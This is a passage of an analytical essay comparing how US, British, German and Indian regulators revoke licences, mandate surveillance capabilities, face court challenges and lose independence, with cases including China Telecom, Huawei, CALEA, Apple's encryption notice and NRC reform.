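The FCC gave two main reasons. The first was that the Chinese government controlled the company, Chinese law could compel it to cooperate, and it could use its equipment to monitor American communications or divert them through China. This was a predicted risk, and the FCC didn't have to show that the company had spied on anyone.

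The second reason was that the company had broken two of its five promises. In 2007 it had promised to inform officials before storing American records abroad, but in 2016 it admitted that it had stored some abroad at times in 2013 and 2014. Foreign affiliates, including some in China, could still reach American records through a shared database in 2021, and the FCC found that the company hadn't kept the access logs its own policy required. The company also hadn't told the security agencies when it applied to the FCC in 2010 for two sets of routing codes for international calls, a type of application it called trivial.

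These breaches mattered, though they seem small compared with the penalty, because a mitigation agreement depends on trust. Officials can't watch every access to a database, so they rely on what the company reports. The vaguest promise, to take "all practicable measures", turned out to be the most damaging. It didn't specify a cybersecurity standard or even require a written policy, much as the British nuclear licence requires "adequate arrangements" without defining them. The FCC asked the company to show what measures it had taken, and the company couldn't do so convincingly.

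Less than three weeks before the vote, China Telecom Americas said it would consider stricter conditions. The FCC replied that the company had already had chances to propose some, and that no conditions would resolve the concern about Chinese ownership. The company couldn't change its owner in the way that a nuclear operator facing a shutdown order can usually repair its plant.

### How much of a hearing the company was owed

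China Telecom Americas told the court that the security risk was speculation. It also said the FCC should have let it see the government's evidence, given it a live hearing before a neutral judge and allowed it to correct any breaches.

The D.C. Circuit rejected all of this in *China Telecom (Americas) Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2022). The judges held that the FCC "need not wait for a risk to materialize" before revoking an authorisation, and that either the predicted risk or the broken promises would have been enough to justify revocation.

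The court used a standard constitutional test to decide what hearing the company was owed. It weighed the company's interest in keeping its authorisations, the chance that more procedure would prevent a mistake, and the government's interest in acting without that procedure. The company had a lot to lose, but it hadn't disputed the main facts, such as its ownership, its technical abilities and the foreign access to its records. It disagreed with the FCC about what those facts meant, and witnesses wouldn't have helped to settle that, so the court found that two rounds of written arguments were enough.

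The judges based their decision on the public evidence. They read the classified material privately, only to check that it contained nothing that might have helped the company. This is better than no check, but the company's lawyers had no chance to respond to what the judges read.

The ruling gives regulators a lot of freedom, though perhaps less than it first appears, because the court stressed that the case did not depend on whether anyone was telling the truth. A company that disputed claims about what its own systems could do would have a better argument for a live hearing.

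### After the revocation

The company had asked for at least 18 months to move its customers. The FCC thought 60 days was enough because other carriers offered cheap calls to China and support in Chinese. It required the company to give customers 30 days' notice and promised to publish a guide in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese.

The revocation didn't end all of China Telecom's US business. The company told the FCC that it would continue some services because it provided them as a private carrier, according to Reuters' *China Telecom plans to continue some U.S. services after FCC revokes authorization*. It also sold cloud and data centre services, which it considered outside section 214. Revocation also couldn't retrieve any records that people in China had already copied.

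The FCC revoked the authorisations of China Unicom's American subsidiary in January 2022, and those of Pacific Networks and ComNet soon afterwards. The D.C. Circuit upheld the Pacific Networks and ComNet revocations in *Pacific Networks Corp. v. FCC* (2023), rejecting complaints about both the agency's reasoning and its procedure. The Ninth Circuit did the same for China Unicom in *China Unicom (Americas) Ops. v. FCC* (2024), with one of its three judges dissenting.

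### HKT

HKT, Hong Kong's leading telephone company, was a harder case because the Chinese state didn't own most of it. China Unicom holds roughly 18% of HKT's parent, PCCW, according to Engadget's *The FCC wants to expel one of Hong Kong's biggest telecom operators*. In the FCC's *Order to Show Cause* (2025), FCC staff told HKT to explain why it should keep its 12 international authorisations, which dated from 1998 to 2003. The order notes that the authorisations appeared to be subject to a security agreement signed in 2001.

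On 30 October 2026 HKT agreed to end its American services. The consent decree, described in The Straits Times' *Hong Kong telecom company agrees to halt US operations under pressure*, gave it 30 days to apply to discontinue them and until 1 September 2027 to end them. In return, the FCC dropped its revocation case. HKT's customers get ten months to find another carrier, five times as long as China Telecom's did. But the FCC never had to prove that an 18% stake in the parent was dangerous, and no court will now test that argument. As with EchoStar, the FCC got the result by threatening revocation, without making a finding against the company.

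The FCC has also begun to turn security promises into general rules. The day before the HKT settlement, it voted to overhaul international authorisations. The law firm Wiley explains in *Unpacking The FCC's International Section 214 Overhaul* (2026) that holders will have to meet baseline cybersecurity practices within a year of the rules taking effect, disclose most owners with 5% or more, and report material changes within 30 days. They can keep equipment on the FCC's Covered List that they have already installed, but they may not add more. The list names products and services that the government considers an unacceptable security risk. An earlier proposal, the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats in Domestic Telecommunications Service* (2026), would exclude companies on the list from the automatic domestic authorisation.

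### Britain's order to remove Huawei

Withdrawing authorisations would have made little sense in Britain, where Huawei, the suspect company, supplied equipment for the networks but didn't run them. BT, Vodafone and other operators had bought the equipment legally, and tens of millions of people depended on it.

The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 created a narrower power. A minister can designate a supplier as a security concern and then issue a designated vendor direction, which tells operators how they may use its products. The minister must consider the direction necessary for national security and proportionate, and must normally consult the operators and the supplier first. In October 2022 the government designated Huawei and sent directions to 35 operators. The main requirements were to:

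- stop installing new Huawei equipment in 5G networks immediately;
- remove Huawei from the network core, which routes traffic and manages customers' connections, by 31 December 2023;
- reduce Huawei's share of full-fibre access networks to 35% by 31 October 2025;
- remove Huawei from 5G networks entirely by the end of 2027.

This case also rested on a prediction. Since 2010 a centre in Banbury, which Huawei paid for and British intelligence oversaw, had examined the company's products. It found serious engineering defects but didn't attribute them to the Chinese state. After American sanctions cut Huawei off from many of its usual chips, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that it could no longer be confident in the security of future products made with substitutes. The government decided on full removal in July 2020.

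The government originally wanted Huawei out of the core by January 2023, but allowed another 11 months after operators complained of delays caused by the pandemic and supply shortages. BT missed the later date too. It said it had moved more than 99% of its core traffic to other equipment, but some older services still relied on Huawei. Ministers can fine an operator up to 10% of its turnover, or £100,000 a day for a continuing breach, but they don't appear to have fined BT.

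The operators paid for the work. BT put its cost at about £500 million, and the government estimated in 2020 that its restrictions would cost the industry up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

### Paying American carriers to replace equipment

Most of the Huawei equipment in the United States belonged to small rural carriers, which had bought it because it was cheap. In March 2020, Congress created a programme to reimburse them for replacing equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese manufacturer, and provided $1.9 billion that December.

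Carriers asked for about $5.6 billion. The FCC reviewed their estimates and approved $4.98 billion, which was $3.08 billion more than it had. It gave priority to carriers with up to two million customers, but could cover only about 40% of their approved costs. A carrier normally had a year from its first payment to finish the work. Many couldn't afford to, and the FCC repeatedly gave them more time.

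In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion and repay it by auctioning spectrum licences. Two companies backed by Dish had won many of these licences in 2015 but failed to pay for them. Congress had created the programme nearly five years earlier, and some rural networks still contained equipment that the government considered a threat.

There is a good argument for paying these carriers, since they had bought the equipment lawfully and some might have gone out of business without help. But once the government had promised to pay, carriers could remove the equipment only as fast as the money arrived. Britain avoided this problem by making large companies pay for the removal themselves, although it also gave them more than seven years from its 2020 decision to remove such equipment from their 5G networks.

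### Acting on a prediction

At Davis-Besse, NRC staff hesitated to order a shutdown without absolute proof of a violation, although the law let them act on a potential hazard. Telecommunications officials in both countries acted on predictions much more confidently. American judges are unusually deferential when an agency cites national security. A company's ownership is also easier to establish than a crack in a reactor's nozzle.

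How quickly the US and British governments acted seems to have depended more on how many people would lose service than on how dangerous they considered the company. The FCC could remove China Telecom in 60 days because few Americans depended on it. Huawei's equipment was spread throughout Britain's networks, and an order to switch it off in 60 days would have cut off millions of people.

Mistaken predictions are also hard to identify, because if a government expels a company before it does any harm, nobody can check whether the company would have done any. Fierce Network's *China bites back after FCC China Telecom order* reports that Beijing complained of "unreasonable suppression of Chinese enterprises" after the 2021 revocation. The FCC's public evidence of Chinese control was strong, but it didn't show how Beijing would have used that control.

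Expelling Chinese carriers also left American networks open to hacking. In late 2024 the US government said that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had broken into American telecommunications companies and stolen customers' call records. The hackers didn't need a Chinese-owned carrier to do this. The cybersecurity duties that the FCC adopted in 2026 address this danger more directly than revocation does, because they apply to American-owned carriers too.

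## How intelligence and police laws make operators build capabilities for the state

A telephone company can obey a wiretap order only if its equipment can pick out one customer's calls and copy them. Many countries therefore make operators install and maintain a mandated capability, a technical function that the state can use later. The police need a separate warrant or court order to use it against a particular person.

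The duty to build an interception capability applies even when nobody is under suspicion, and it doesn't by itself let the police listen to anyone. But the capability is always there, and hackers may find it too. When the hacking group Salt Typhoon broke into American carriers, it also copied information about court-ordered surveillance.

### The American wiretap law

For most of the twentieth century, police could tap a telephone by connecting to its line. Digital exchanges, call forwarding and mobile phones made this unreliable. The Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* explains that Congress passed the Act, usually called CALEA, in October 1994 to preserve the government's ability to conduct surveillance as the technology changed.

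Under the U.S. Code's *Assistance capability requirements*, a carrier's equipment must be able to:

- intercept one subscriber's communications without picking up anyone else's;
- isolate call-identifying information, such as which numbers the subscriber called, if it is reasonably available;
- deliver both to the government somewhere other than the carrier's premises;
- do this unobtrusively, while protecting the privacy of communications that the government has no authority to intercept.

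Suppose a detective gets a court order to tap a suspected drug dealer's phone. She serves it on the carrier, an employee activates the interception, and the carrier's equipment sends copies of the calls to the police. The U.S. Code's *Systems security and integrity* requires that an interception inside a carrier's switching premises begin only with lawful authorisation and the active involvement of one of the carrier's employees.

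Like most British nuclear licence conditions, CALEA sets goals and leaves the design to the company. Law enforcement agencies can't require a specific design or stop a carrier from introducing a new feature. A carrier doesn't have to decrypt a customer's messages unless it provided the encryption and has the information needed to decrypt them. The Act exempts information services, but in 2005 the FCC extended it to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network.

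A court can order a carrier to comply only if the police have no reasonable alternative and compliance is reasonably achievable. The U.S. Code then allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each day of further violation, or at most $3.65 million a year, which is a small sum for a large carrier.

### Who writes the standard and who pays

Under CALEA's safe harbour, a carrier that follows a standard published by an industry body counts as meeting the four requirements. Anyone who thinks the standard is deficient can ask the FCC to set a better one.

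This gave the job to people who understood the equipment but had little reason to include everything the police wanted. The industry published its standard in December 1997. The Justice Department complained that the standard lacked nine capabilities, and in 1999 the FCC ordered carriers to provide six of them. Carriers appealed, and a court sent four of the six back to the FCC. The FCC reaffirmed those four in April 2002 and set a deadline of 30 June, more than seven years after Congress passed the Act.

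Congress also authorised $500 million for changes to equipment that carriers had installed by the start of 1995. Carriers generally had to pay for newer equipment themselves. *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, found that the FBI had spent about $450 million, mostly on bulk software licences for carriers. Yet the FBI estimated that carriers had activated the software on only 10 to 20% of their landline switches, compared with 90% of newer mobile switches.

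Money explains part of the difference. The five landline carriers the auditors interviewed said all their newer switches complied, but only 39% of their older ones did. Some were waiting for the FBI to reimburse them before finishing the work. The government's promise to pay gave companies a reason to wait, as it did in the later programme to replace Huawei equipment.

The auditors couldn't confirm any of these percentages, because carriers didn't have to report whether their switches complied. The FCC told them it didn't know how many carriers there were. A carrier could therefore fail to comply and hope that nobody would ever ask it for a wiretap.

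### Secret notices in Britain

Britain imposes the duty on one company at a time. Under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice, which sets out the help it must be able to provide. The Act defines operators broadly enough to cover Apple's cloud storage. Computer Weekly's *Apple's appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal over the UK's encryption 'backdoor'* notes that a notice can require an operator to remove encryption it applied itself, but doesn't authorise surveillance.

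Before giving a notice, the Home Secretary must consult the operator and consider the notice necessary and proportionate. A Judicial Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees surveillance powers, must then approve it. The operator can ask for a review, in which the Home Secretary consults a Judicial Commissioner and a board of technical experts from industry and government. The operator can then go to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a specialist court. The government must contribute to the operator's costs. If the operator refuses to comply, the government can ask a court for an injunction.

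Parliament strengthened the system in 2024. A minister can now require an operator to tell the government before making a change that would reduce its ability to help with warrants, such as adding stronger encryption. The operator doesn't need consent for the change, whereas a nuclear licensee may need consent before modifying its plant. But the warning gives the government time to issue a technical capability notice that blocks the change. If the operator asks for a review of that notice, it can't make the change while the review is under way.

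A technical capability notice is much like a licence condition written for one company, except that the company needs no licence and the public can't read the condition. The operator may not reveal that it has received a notice without the Home Secretary's permission. The case for secrecy is weaker for a notice that affects millions of customers who aren't suspected of anything than for a police wiretap on a suspect. Andrew Dwyer, an information security lecturer quoted in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026), argues that such a notice shouldn't get the same protection as a live operation. American carriers, after all, work to published interception standards.

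### Australia's limit and India's licences

Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 lets an agency ask a company for voluntary help, or order it to give help it can already give. The Attorney-General, with the agreement of the communications minister, can also order a company to build a new capability.

None of these may require a company to build a "systemic weakness" into encryption or other electronic protection, or stop it from fixing one. The Act defines this as a weakness that affects a whole class of technology, and excludes one introduced selectively on devices or services connected with a particular person. For example, the government might ask a company to send altered software to one suspect's phone, but not to weaken every phone it sells. A targeted weakness is still unlawful if it is likely to expose other people's data to outsiders.

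Critics doubt that companies can always separate the two, because software that works on one phone may work on every phone of the same model. The bar has rarely been tested in public. Australian police mostly used voluntary requests in the Act's first years, and the published figures show no orders to build anything.

India's telecommunications licences have required operators to install interception equipment and let the authorities monitor traffic, so an operator that refused would risk losing its right to do business. India has also built a Central Monitoring System, designed to let officials start an interception without going through the operator's staff. This is faster, but it bypasses the employees who could ask to see the authorisation.

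### Apple's encrypted cloud

Apple normally keeps a copy of the keys to its customers' iCloud data, so it can decrypt the data when it receives a valid warrant. Customers who turn on Advanced Data Protection hold the only keys, and Apple can't read their backups, photos or notes even if a court orders it to.

The Home Office gave Apple a technical capability notice in January 2025, according to Computer Weekly, and the Washington Post revealed it on 7 February. A later tribunal document, based on "assumed facts", described an order covering iCloud data generally, not only data under Advanced Data Protection, for users anywhere in the world. The assumed facts let the parties debate the law in public without the government admitting that the notice existed. Privacy International complained in *Our case against UK Government's secret surveillance orders* that this forced everyone to keep up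 a fiction.

Apple didn't build a way into Advanced Data Protection. Later in February it stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain, and said existing users would have to turn it off. Their backups, photos and notes went back to ordinary encryption, for which Apple holds the keys. IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order* reports that iMessage, FaceTime, saved passwords and health data kept their end-to-end encryption.

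American politicians objected because the order could have covered Americans' data. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, ordered a legal review, and President Trump compared the demand to "something that you hear about with China". On 19 August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. But the Financial Times reported on 1 October that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. That order reportedly applied only to British users.

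Apple had gone to the tribunal in early 2025. The Home Office wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the two judges, Singh and Johnson, refused in April. Privacy International, the campaign group Liberty and two individuals brought their own claim. The tribunal later dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple started a second in July 2026.

The Home Office still wouldn't confirm that there was a notice, and in February 2026 Britain's information regulator upheld the department's refusal to say whether it held any information about one (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). According to the judges in the second case (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026), two members of Congress told the tribunal that Apple had permission to brief the US Vice President, the Attorney General and their staff, but not to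 discuss the matter in more detail with Congress.

On 19 November 2026 those judges confirmed that the Home Secretary had given Apple a notice, although the government had argued that confirming this would damage national security. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) points out that the government produced no assessment showing that the disclosures of April 2025 had done any harm. The government also claimed to have investigated newspaper reports quoting British officials and found no government source, but gave no details.

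The judges haven't decided whether the notice is lawful, and expect to hear that argument in the first half of 2027. They also haven't decided how much of the notice the public may see. British customers still can't use Advanced Data Protection. A government spokesperson told Martin that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police.

The government appears to have got access to British users' cloud data without a ruling that it was entitled to it, but it seems to have abandoned its claim to other users' data. Apple avoided building a new means of access by withdrawing a product from one country. Any company that sells software worldwide can do the same, but a nuclear operator can't withdraw a reactor.

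### When intruders use the function

In the best-known misuse of an interception function, unknown intruders used the one in Vodafone Greece's network to listen to about 100 mobile phones from 2004 until early 2005. The targets included the prime minister, several ministers and senior defence officials. Greek police weren't using the function at the time, so it exposed the country to this risk without any benefit. Greece's communications privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million in 2006, but no court has convicted anyone of the interception.

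By the end of 2024 the White House had counted nine American telecommunications companies among Salt Typhoon's victims. The hackers took records and intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government and politics. Surveillance records are especially valuable to a foreign intelligence service because they can show which of its agents the police are watching.

CALEA is only partly to blame for this. Much of it was possible because the networks were poorly secured, and carriers keep call records for billing whether or not they have to provide wiretaps. But the interception system did create one of the targets, the surveillance requests. In December 2024 the US government's cybersecurity agency advised senior officials and politicians to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, a few weeks before the British government gave Apple its notice.

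In January 2025, days before Trump took office, the FCC ruled that CALEA requires carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access and interception. It based the ruling on the section that allows interceptions only with lawful authorisation and an employee's involvement. It also proposed requiring companies to certify every year that they had a cybersecurity plan. That November, under Carr as chairman, the FCC voted 2 to 1 to withdraw the ruling and the proposal. It called the ruling unlawful and ineffective, and cited security improvements that carriers had promised voluntarily.

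The section's wording partly supports Carr's view, since it governs how an interception starts and doesn't mention the rest of the network. It is harder to argue that carriers have no duty to protect the interception system itself. If a hacker can operate that system, the carrier hasn't ensured that only authorised interceptions take place. The FCC could have kept a narrower ruling on that basis. The cybersecurity rules it adopted in October 2026 fill some of the gap, but they apply to holders of international authorisations and don't rest on CALEA.

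### The argument over built-in access

Governments argue that a warrant is useless if the company can't carry it out. Judges can already authorise the police to search houses and cars and open parcels, and officials see no reason why a company's choice of encryption should stop the police from reading a suspect's files. They also say that companies must build the capability before a crime occurs, because a company can't redesign its network in the hours after a kidnapping is reported.

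Security engineers reply that nobody knows in advance who the next suspect will be, so the function has to work on every customer. Anyone who gains control of it, such as a foreign spy or a corrupt employee, may be able to reach all of them. Jurgita Miseviciute of Proton, a company that sells encrypted email, told TechRadar that no backdoor "only lets the good guys in". A company that builds access for one government will also find it harder to refuse another, which may have weaker court oversight and use the access against dissidents.

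The engineers' case is much stronger for end-to-end encryption than for ordinary telephone calls. A carrier already handles calls in a form it can copy, so an interception function adds risk to a system that was never fully private. With Advanced Data Protection, Apple had removed its own access altogether. To restore it, Apple would have to hold keys again, which thieves could try to steal. CALEA reflects this difference by requiring carriers to decrypt only what they already can, but British notices can require more.

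It is hard to say whether the benefits of built-in access are worth the risk. Police rarely publish enough to show which cases they would have lost without it, and companies may never discover the most skilful intrusions. Police can also seize a suspect's phone or use records of who contacted whom, but these methods only partly make up for not having built-in access. The Greek and American cases show that the danger is real, but not how often such intrusions happen.

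### A capability that is ready when the order comes

Regulators in any industry like mandated capabilities because they save time. A regulator may have the legal power to give an order that the company can't carry out. If the company has already installed the necessary function, the regulator can expect results within hours and doesn't have to argue about feasibility during an emergency. America's proposed AI Kill Switch Act would apply this idea to AI developers by requiring them to maintain a shutdown function.

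CALEA's history suggests that requiring companies to build a capability isn't enough to ensure that it works. A carrier could go for years without proving that its wiretap function worked, whereas a nuclear operator has to test its emergency diesel generators regularly. A regulator that wants to rely on a function needs to test it regularly, preferably without warning, and to penalise failures heavily enough to matter to a large company.

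It also has to decide who can activate the function. If a company employee has to activate it, they can check the order but can also delay it. Giving officials direct control removes both the check and the delay.

The risk from misuse depends on what the function does. Someone who misuses a wiretap can listen for months without anyone noticing, as happened in Greece, whereas misuse of a shutdown function causes an outage, which could be very costly but which the company would notice almost immediately. A function that let officials copy an AI developer's model weights would be closer to a wiretap, because a thief could use it and leave the original weights untouched.

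## What courts, compensation and politics do to a licensor's power

A licensor gets its powers from statutes, so courts can overturn its decisions, and politicians can rewrite its rules or replace its leaders. Judges have stopped the FCC from cancelling licences, declared a German reactor shutdown unlawful two years after it happened, and cancelled 122 licences that an Indian minister had granted.

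### NextWave and the bankruptcy courts

In 1996 NextWave, a start-up, bid about $4.7 billion for mobile licences at FCC auctions. It paid roughly a tenth and promised the rest in instalments. Under the FCC's rules, a licence is cancelled automatically if the winning bidder misses a payment, as the Department of Justice later told the Supreme Court.

NextWave couldn't raise the money and filed for bankruptcy in 1998. In January 2000 the FCC announced that the licences had cancelled automatically and that it would auction them again. The bankruptcy court declared the cancellation "null and void", but an appeals court reversed that decision, according to *FCC v. NextWave Personal Communications Inc* (2003). The FCC then held its auction, and other companies bid about $16 billion for the licences. A few months later a different appeals court ruled for NextWave. The Supreme Court agreed in 2003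 by 8 votes to 1, and the FCC had to abandon the resale.

The Bankruptcy Code forbids a government body to revoke a bankrupt company's licence solely because the company hasn't paid a debt that bankruptcy can cancel. The FCC said it insisted on payment for a regulatory reason, to put spectrum in the hands of whoever valued it most. The Supreme Court held that this motive made no difference, because the missed payment triggered the revocation of the licence.

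The ruling is narrow, as WilmerHale's *Finality in the Struggle Between NextWave and the FCC?* (2003) noted, and it wouldn't protect a bankrupt company that had broken a safety condition. The FCC lost because it had lent NextWave the money to buy its licences, which made it the company's creditor as well as its regulator. A state that both invests in a company and licenses it could face similar suspicion about its motives.

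### Biblis and the cost of an unlawful order

Days after the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, the German government decided that the country's seven oldest reactors should stop for three months while experts reviewed their safety. German states supervise reactors, so Hesse's environment ministry ordered the energy company RWE to shut down Biblis A and not to restart Biblis B, which was already off for maintenance.

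RWE sued, and in 2013 Hesse's highest administrative court held the orders unlawful because the ministry hadn't given RWE a hearing first and hadn't shown that the plant met the statute's conditions for a temporary shutdown. Those conditions require a breach of the rules or a danger from radiation. An accident in Japan was a good reason to review German reactors, but to order a shutdown the ministry had to connect the accident to a danger at Biblis.

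The ruling made no difference to the reactors, because parliament had already passed a law in the summer of 2011 that closed them permanently. RWE claimed about €235 million from the state for the three months. E.ON, another operator, lost a similar claim in 2016 because it hadn't challenged the orders when it received them. In 2021 the federal government agreed to pay the four nuclear operators about €2.4 billion for losses caused by the permanent phase-out, and they dropped their remaining cases.

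The state therefore got the shutdown it wanted but spent a decade arguing about compensation. Germany could afford this, but an official deciding whether to sign an order may worry more about a damages claim than a national government does. The failure to hold a hearing was also an avoidable mistake. The FCC also acted on a predicted danger when it expelled China Telecom, but it took written arguments twice and explained the danger at length. The courts upheld its decision.

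### India's 122 cancelled licences

In January 2008 India's telecommunications minister, A. Raja, issued 122 mobile licences at prices set in 2001. He awarded them on a first-come, first-served basis and brought forward the cut-off date after companies had applied. In February 2012 the Supreme Court found the process arbitrary and cancelled all of them. It delayed the cancellations by four months, later extended the delay, and told the government to auction the spectrum.

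Some of the losers were foreign companies that had bought into Indian licensees after the awards. Norway's Telenor had paid more than $1 billion for its stake in one licensee. Telenor and Russia's Sistema both threatened claims under international investment agreements, then bought spectrum again at the new auctions. Khaitan Holdings, a Mauritian company with shares in the licensee Loop Telecom, took India to arbitration. Loop itself asked for its entry fee back, but the Supreme Court refused in 2022. In 2017, a trial court had acquitted Raja and the other defendants of corruption.

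A licensor that skips proper procedure when it grants licences can lose control of what happens to them. The Indian government hadn't asked for the cancellations but had to deal with stranded customers and angry investors. Under investment treaties, arbitrators can also order a state to compensate a foreign investor even if the country's own courts have found the licence invalid.

### Fines after FCC v. AT&T

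American regulators also fine licensees, but for two years it was unclear whether many regulators still could. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the Securities and Exchange Commission couldn't impose penalties for fraud through its in-house process, because the Constitution guarantees a jury trial in such cases. That year the FCC fined the big mobile carriers for mishandling customers' location data. AT&T, which was fined $57 million, argued that it too was entitled to a jury.

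In June 2026 the Supreme Court voted 8 to 1 to uphold the FCC's procedure for fining companies. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the fines are constitutional because they aren't binding. A company can refuse to pay, owes no interest, and can wait for the Justice Department to sue, which it must do within five years. The government then has to prove its case to a jury from the beginning. Until a court orders payment, the FCC can't hold the unpaid fine against the company in other proceedings, such as a licence application.

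More companies may now refuse to pay fines and wait to see whether the Justice Department sues. The ruling probably doesn't weaken shutdown powers, because an order to stop operating isn't a fine. It makes those powers more important, since an American regulator that wants a quick result has to rely on what it can permit or forbid.

### Who controls the regulator

Congress designed the NRC to be partly independent of the White House. Its five commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, no more than three can belong to the same party, and under the statute the president can remove one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

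On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC, in Executive Order 14300, to rewrite its regulations and decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. On 13 June he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, a Democrat and former chairman, without alleging any misconduct. Hanson said the dismissal was contrary to law.

The Supreme Court settled most of the legal question a year later in a case about another agency. Trump had removed Rebecca Slaughter and a colleague from the Federal Trade Commission because keeping them was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities", according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026). On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court upheld the removals by 6 votes to 3 and overruled the 1935 precedent that had protected independent commissioners from such removals. Chief Justice Roberts argued that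 officials who use the president's power must answer to him so that voters can hold him accountable.

Clark, Cheuk and Farah (2026), in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*, report that Justice Sotomayor's dissent named the NRC among the agencies likely to lose their independence. They also quote Ari Peskoe, a Harvard lawyer, who pointed out that the ruling doesn't explicitly end job protection at the federal energy regulator. It doesn't explicitly end it at the NRC either. But the Court left room for such protection only at agencies that exercise no executive power, and the NRC hardly fits that description, since it licenses reactors and shuts them down. The Court treated the Federal Reserve as a special case because of the central bank's history (The Spokesman-Review, *Supreme Court expands presidential power by allowing firing of trade commissioner*, 2026).

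Roberts's argument has some force. Voters can't remove a commissioner, and an agency that nobody can overrule may stay too cautious for decades. But under the ruling, a licensee facing an unwelcome order can complain to the White House, and the president can dismiss a commissioner who won't back down.

### What the NRC changed in 2026

Executive Order 14300 gave the NRC nine months to propose its new rules and 18 months to finish them (NRC, *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*). The final deadline was therefore 23 November 2026. In March the agency said it was on target (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026), but it proposed one broad overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight only on 11 September (Goldberg, *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, 2026).

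Three changes from October and November affect how much outside scrutiny an application gets:

- Applicants can reuse test data and analysis from reactors that the Energy Department or the military has already authorised. Critics told the NRC that this could bypass independent civilian review, and the agency added wording to say that safety standards stay the same, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*.
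- Contested hearings, in which opponents challenge an application, now have to finish within 18, 12 or six months depending on complexity. They begin before NRC staff have completed their technical review, as The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) describes.
- The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts that dates from the 1950s, would no longer review licence renewals by default. It would also lose its right to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days. The change takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

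The NRC responded to some criticism by dropping plans to restrict representation by non-lawyers and to make opponents argue the merits of their objections before it agreed to hear them, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The new hearing timetables don't apply to enforcement cases, so they don't change the NRC's power to order a shutdown.

### Is the reform overdue or dangerous?

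The case for reform starts with how few reactors the United States has built. Trump complained in the order that only two of the reactors the NRC had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. Those two, at Vogtle in Georgia, were about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent about $500 million preparing its first design for NRC review. A regulator also does harm if it makes a safe design unaffordable, because coal or gas may supply the electricity instead.

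However, the NRC caused only part of this. It licensed the Vogtle reactors in 2012, and most of the later delay came from construction problems and the manufacturer's bankruptcy. NuScale also got its approval, but its first planned plant was cancelled in 2023 because the power would have cost too much.

Opponents such as the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, think the administration is weakening nuclear safety standards to meet that industry's demand for electricity. The institute argued in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) that the government was using talk of an AI race with China to justify this. There is good evidence for the link to AI. An order that Trump signed on the same day as the NRC order treats powering AI data centres as a matter of national security, and ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026) links his goal of quadrupling nuclear output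 to the AI boom. But the nuclear industry wanted faster reviews long before AI made the campaign for them more urgent, and Congress passed a law to speed up reactor licensing in June 2024 with support from both parties.

The effect on safety is harder to judge, as the dispute over radiation doses shows. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, told reporters that by dropping the duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", the agency was "just removing the ambiguity". Nieh's claim is compatible with a warning from Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists that some permitted doses could rise while staying under the maximum limits, which aren't changing.

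The stronger worry is that the NRC is speeding up while it loses experienced people. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that "interns and fellows" would replace the senior staff who had left. In 2024 Congress gave the agency new powers to hire people directly and pay them more, but by July 2026 it had used neither and had only paid 18 employees bonuses totalling $335,000, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power*. A short deadline is reasonable if reviewers can meet it. If they can't, they have to refuse the application or approve something they don't fully understand, and an agency under this much pressure to approve reactors will find it hard to refuse.

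Britain is pursuing some of the same aims. In November 2025 a government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton made 47 recommendations. They included creating a single commission to take final decisions where several regulators now overlap, and spending less effort on risks that are already very low. The government accepted the recommendations in principle within days and said it would carry them out within two years, subject to legislation. Environmental groups objected to proposals that would loosen wildlife protections. The plan reorganises the regulators but doesn't rely on ministers being able to sack people for unwelcome safety decisions.

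### Using a licence to get something else

A company that needs a regulator's permission has a reason to please it, even on matters the regulator has no power over. The FCC has used this leverage repeatedly since Carr became chairman.

Carr began by reviving complaints against ABC, CBS and NBC stations that his predecessor had dismissed days earlier. The CBS complaint concerned the editing of an interview with Kamala Harris, over which Trump was also suing the network in his own name. CBS's parent, Paramount, needed the FCC's consent to transfer its station licences to a new owner, Skydance. Paramount paid $16 million in July 2025 to settle Trump's lawsuit, and Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias at CBS. The FCC approved the transfer later that month. Carr denied that the approval was connected to the settlement.

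The pattern extends beyond broadcasting. In May 2025 Verizon told Carr that it was ending its diversity programmes, and the FCC approved its $20 billion purchase of another carrier, Frontier, the next day. When Carr criticised Jimmy Kimmel that September, Nexstar, a station owner that needed the FCC's approval for a $6.2 billion merger, was one of the first companies to drop Kimmel's show.

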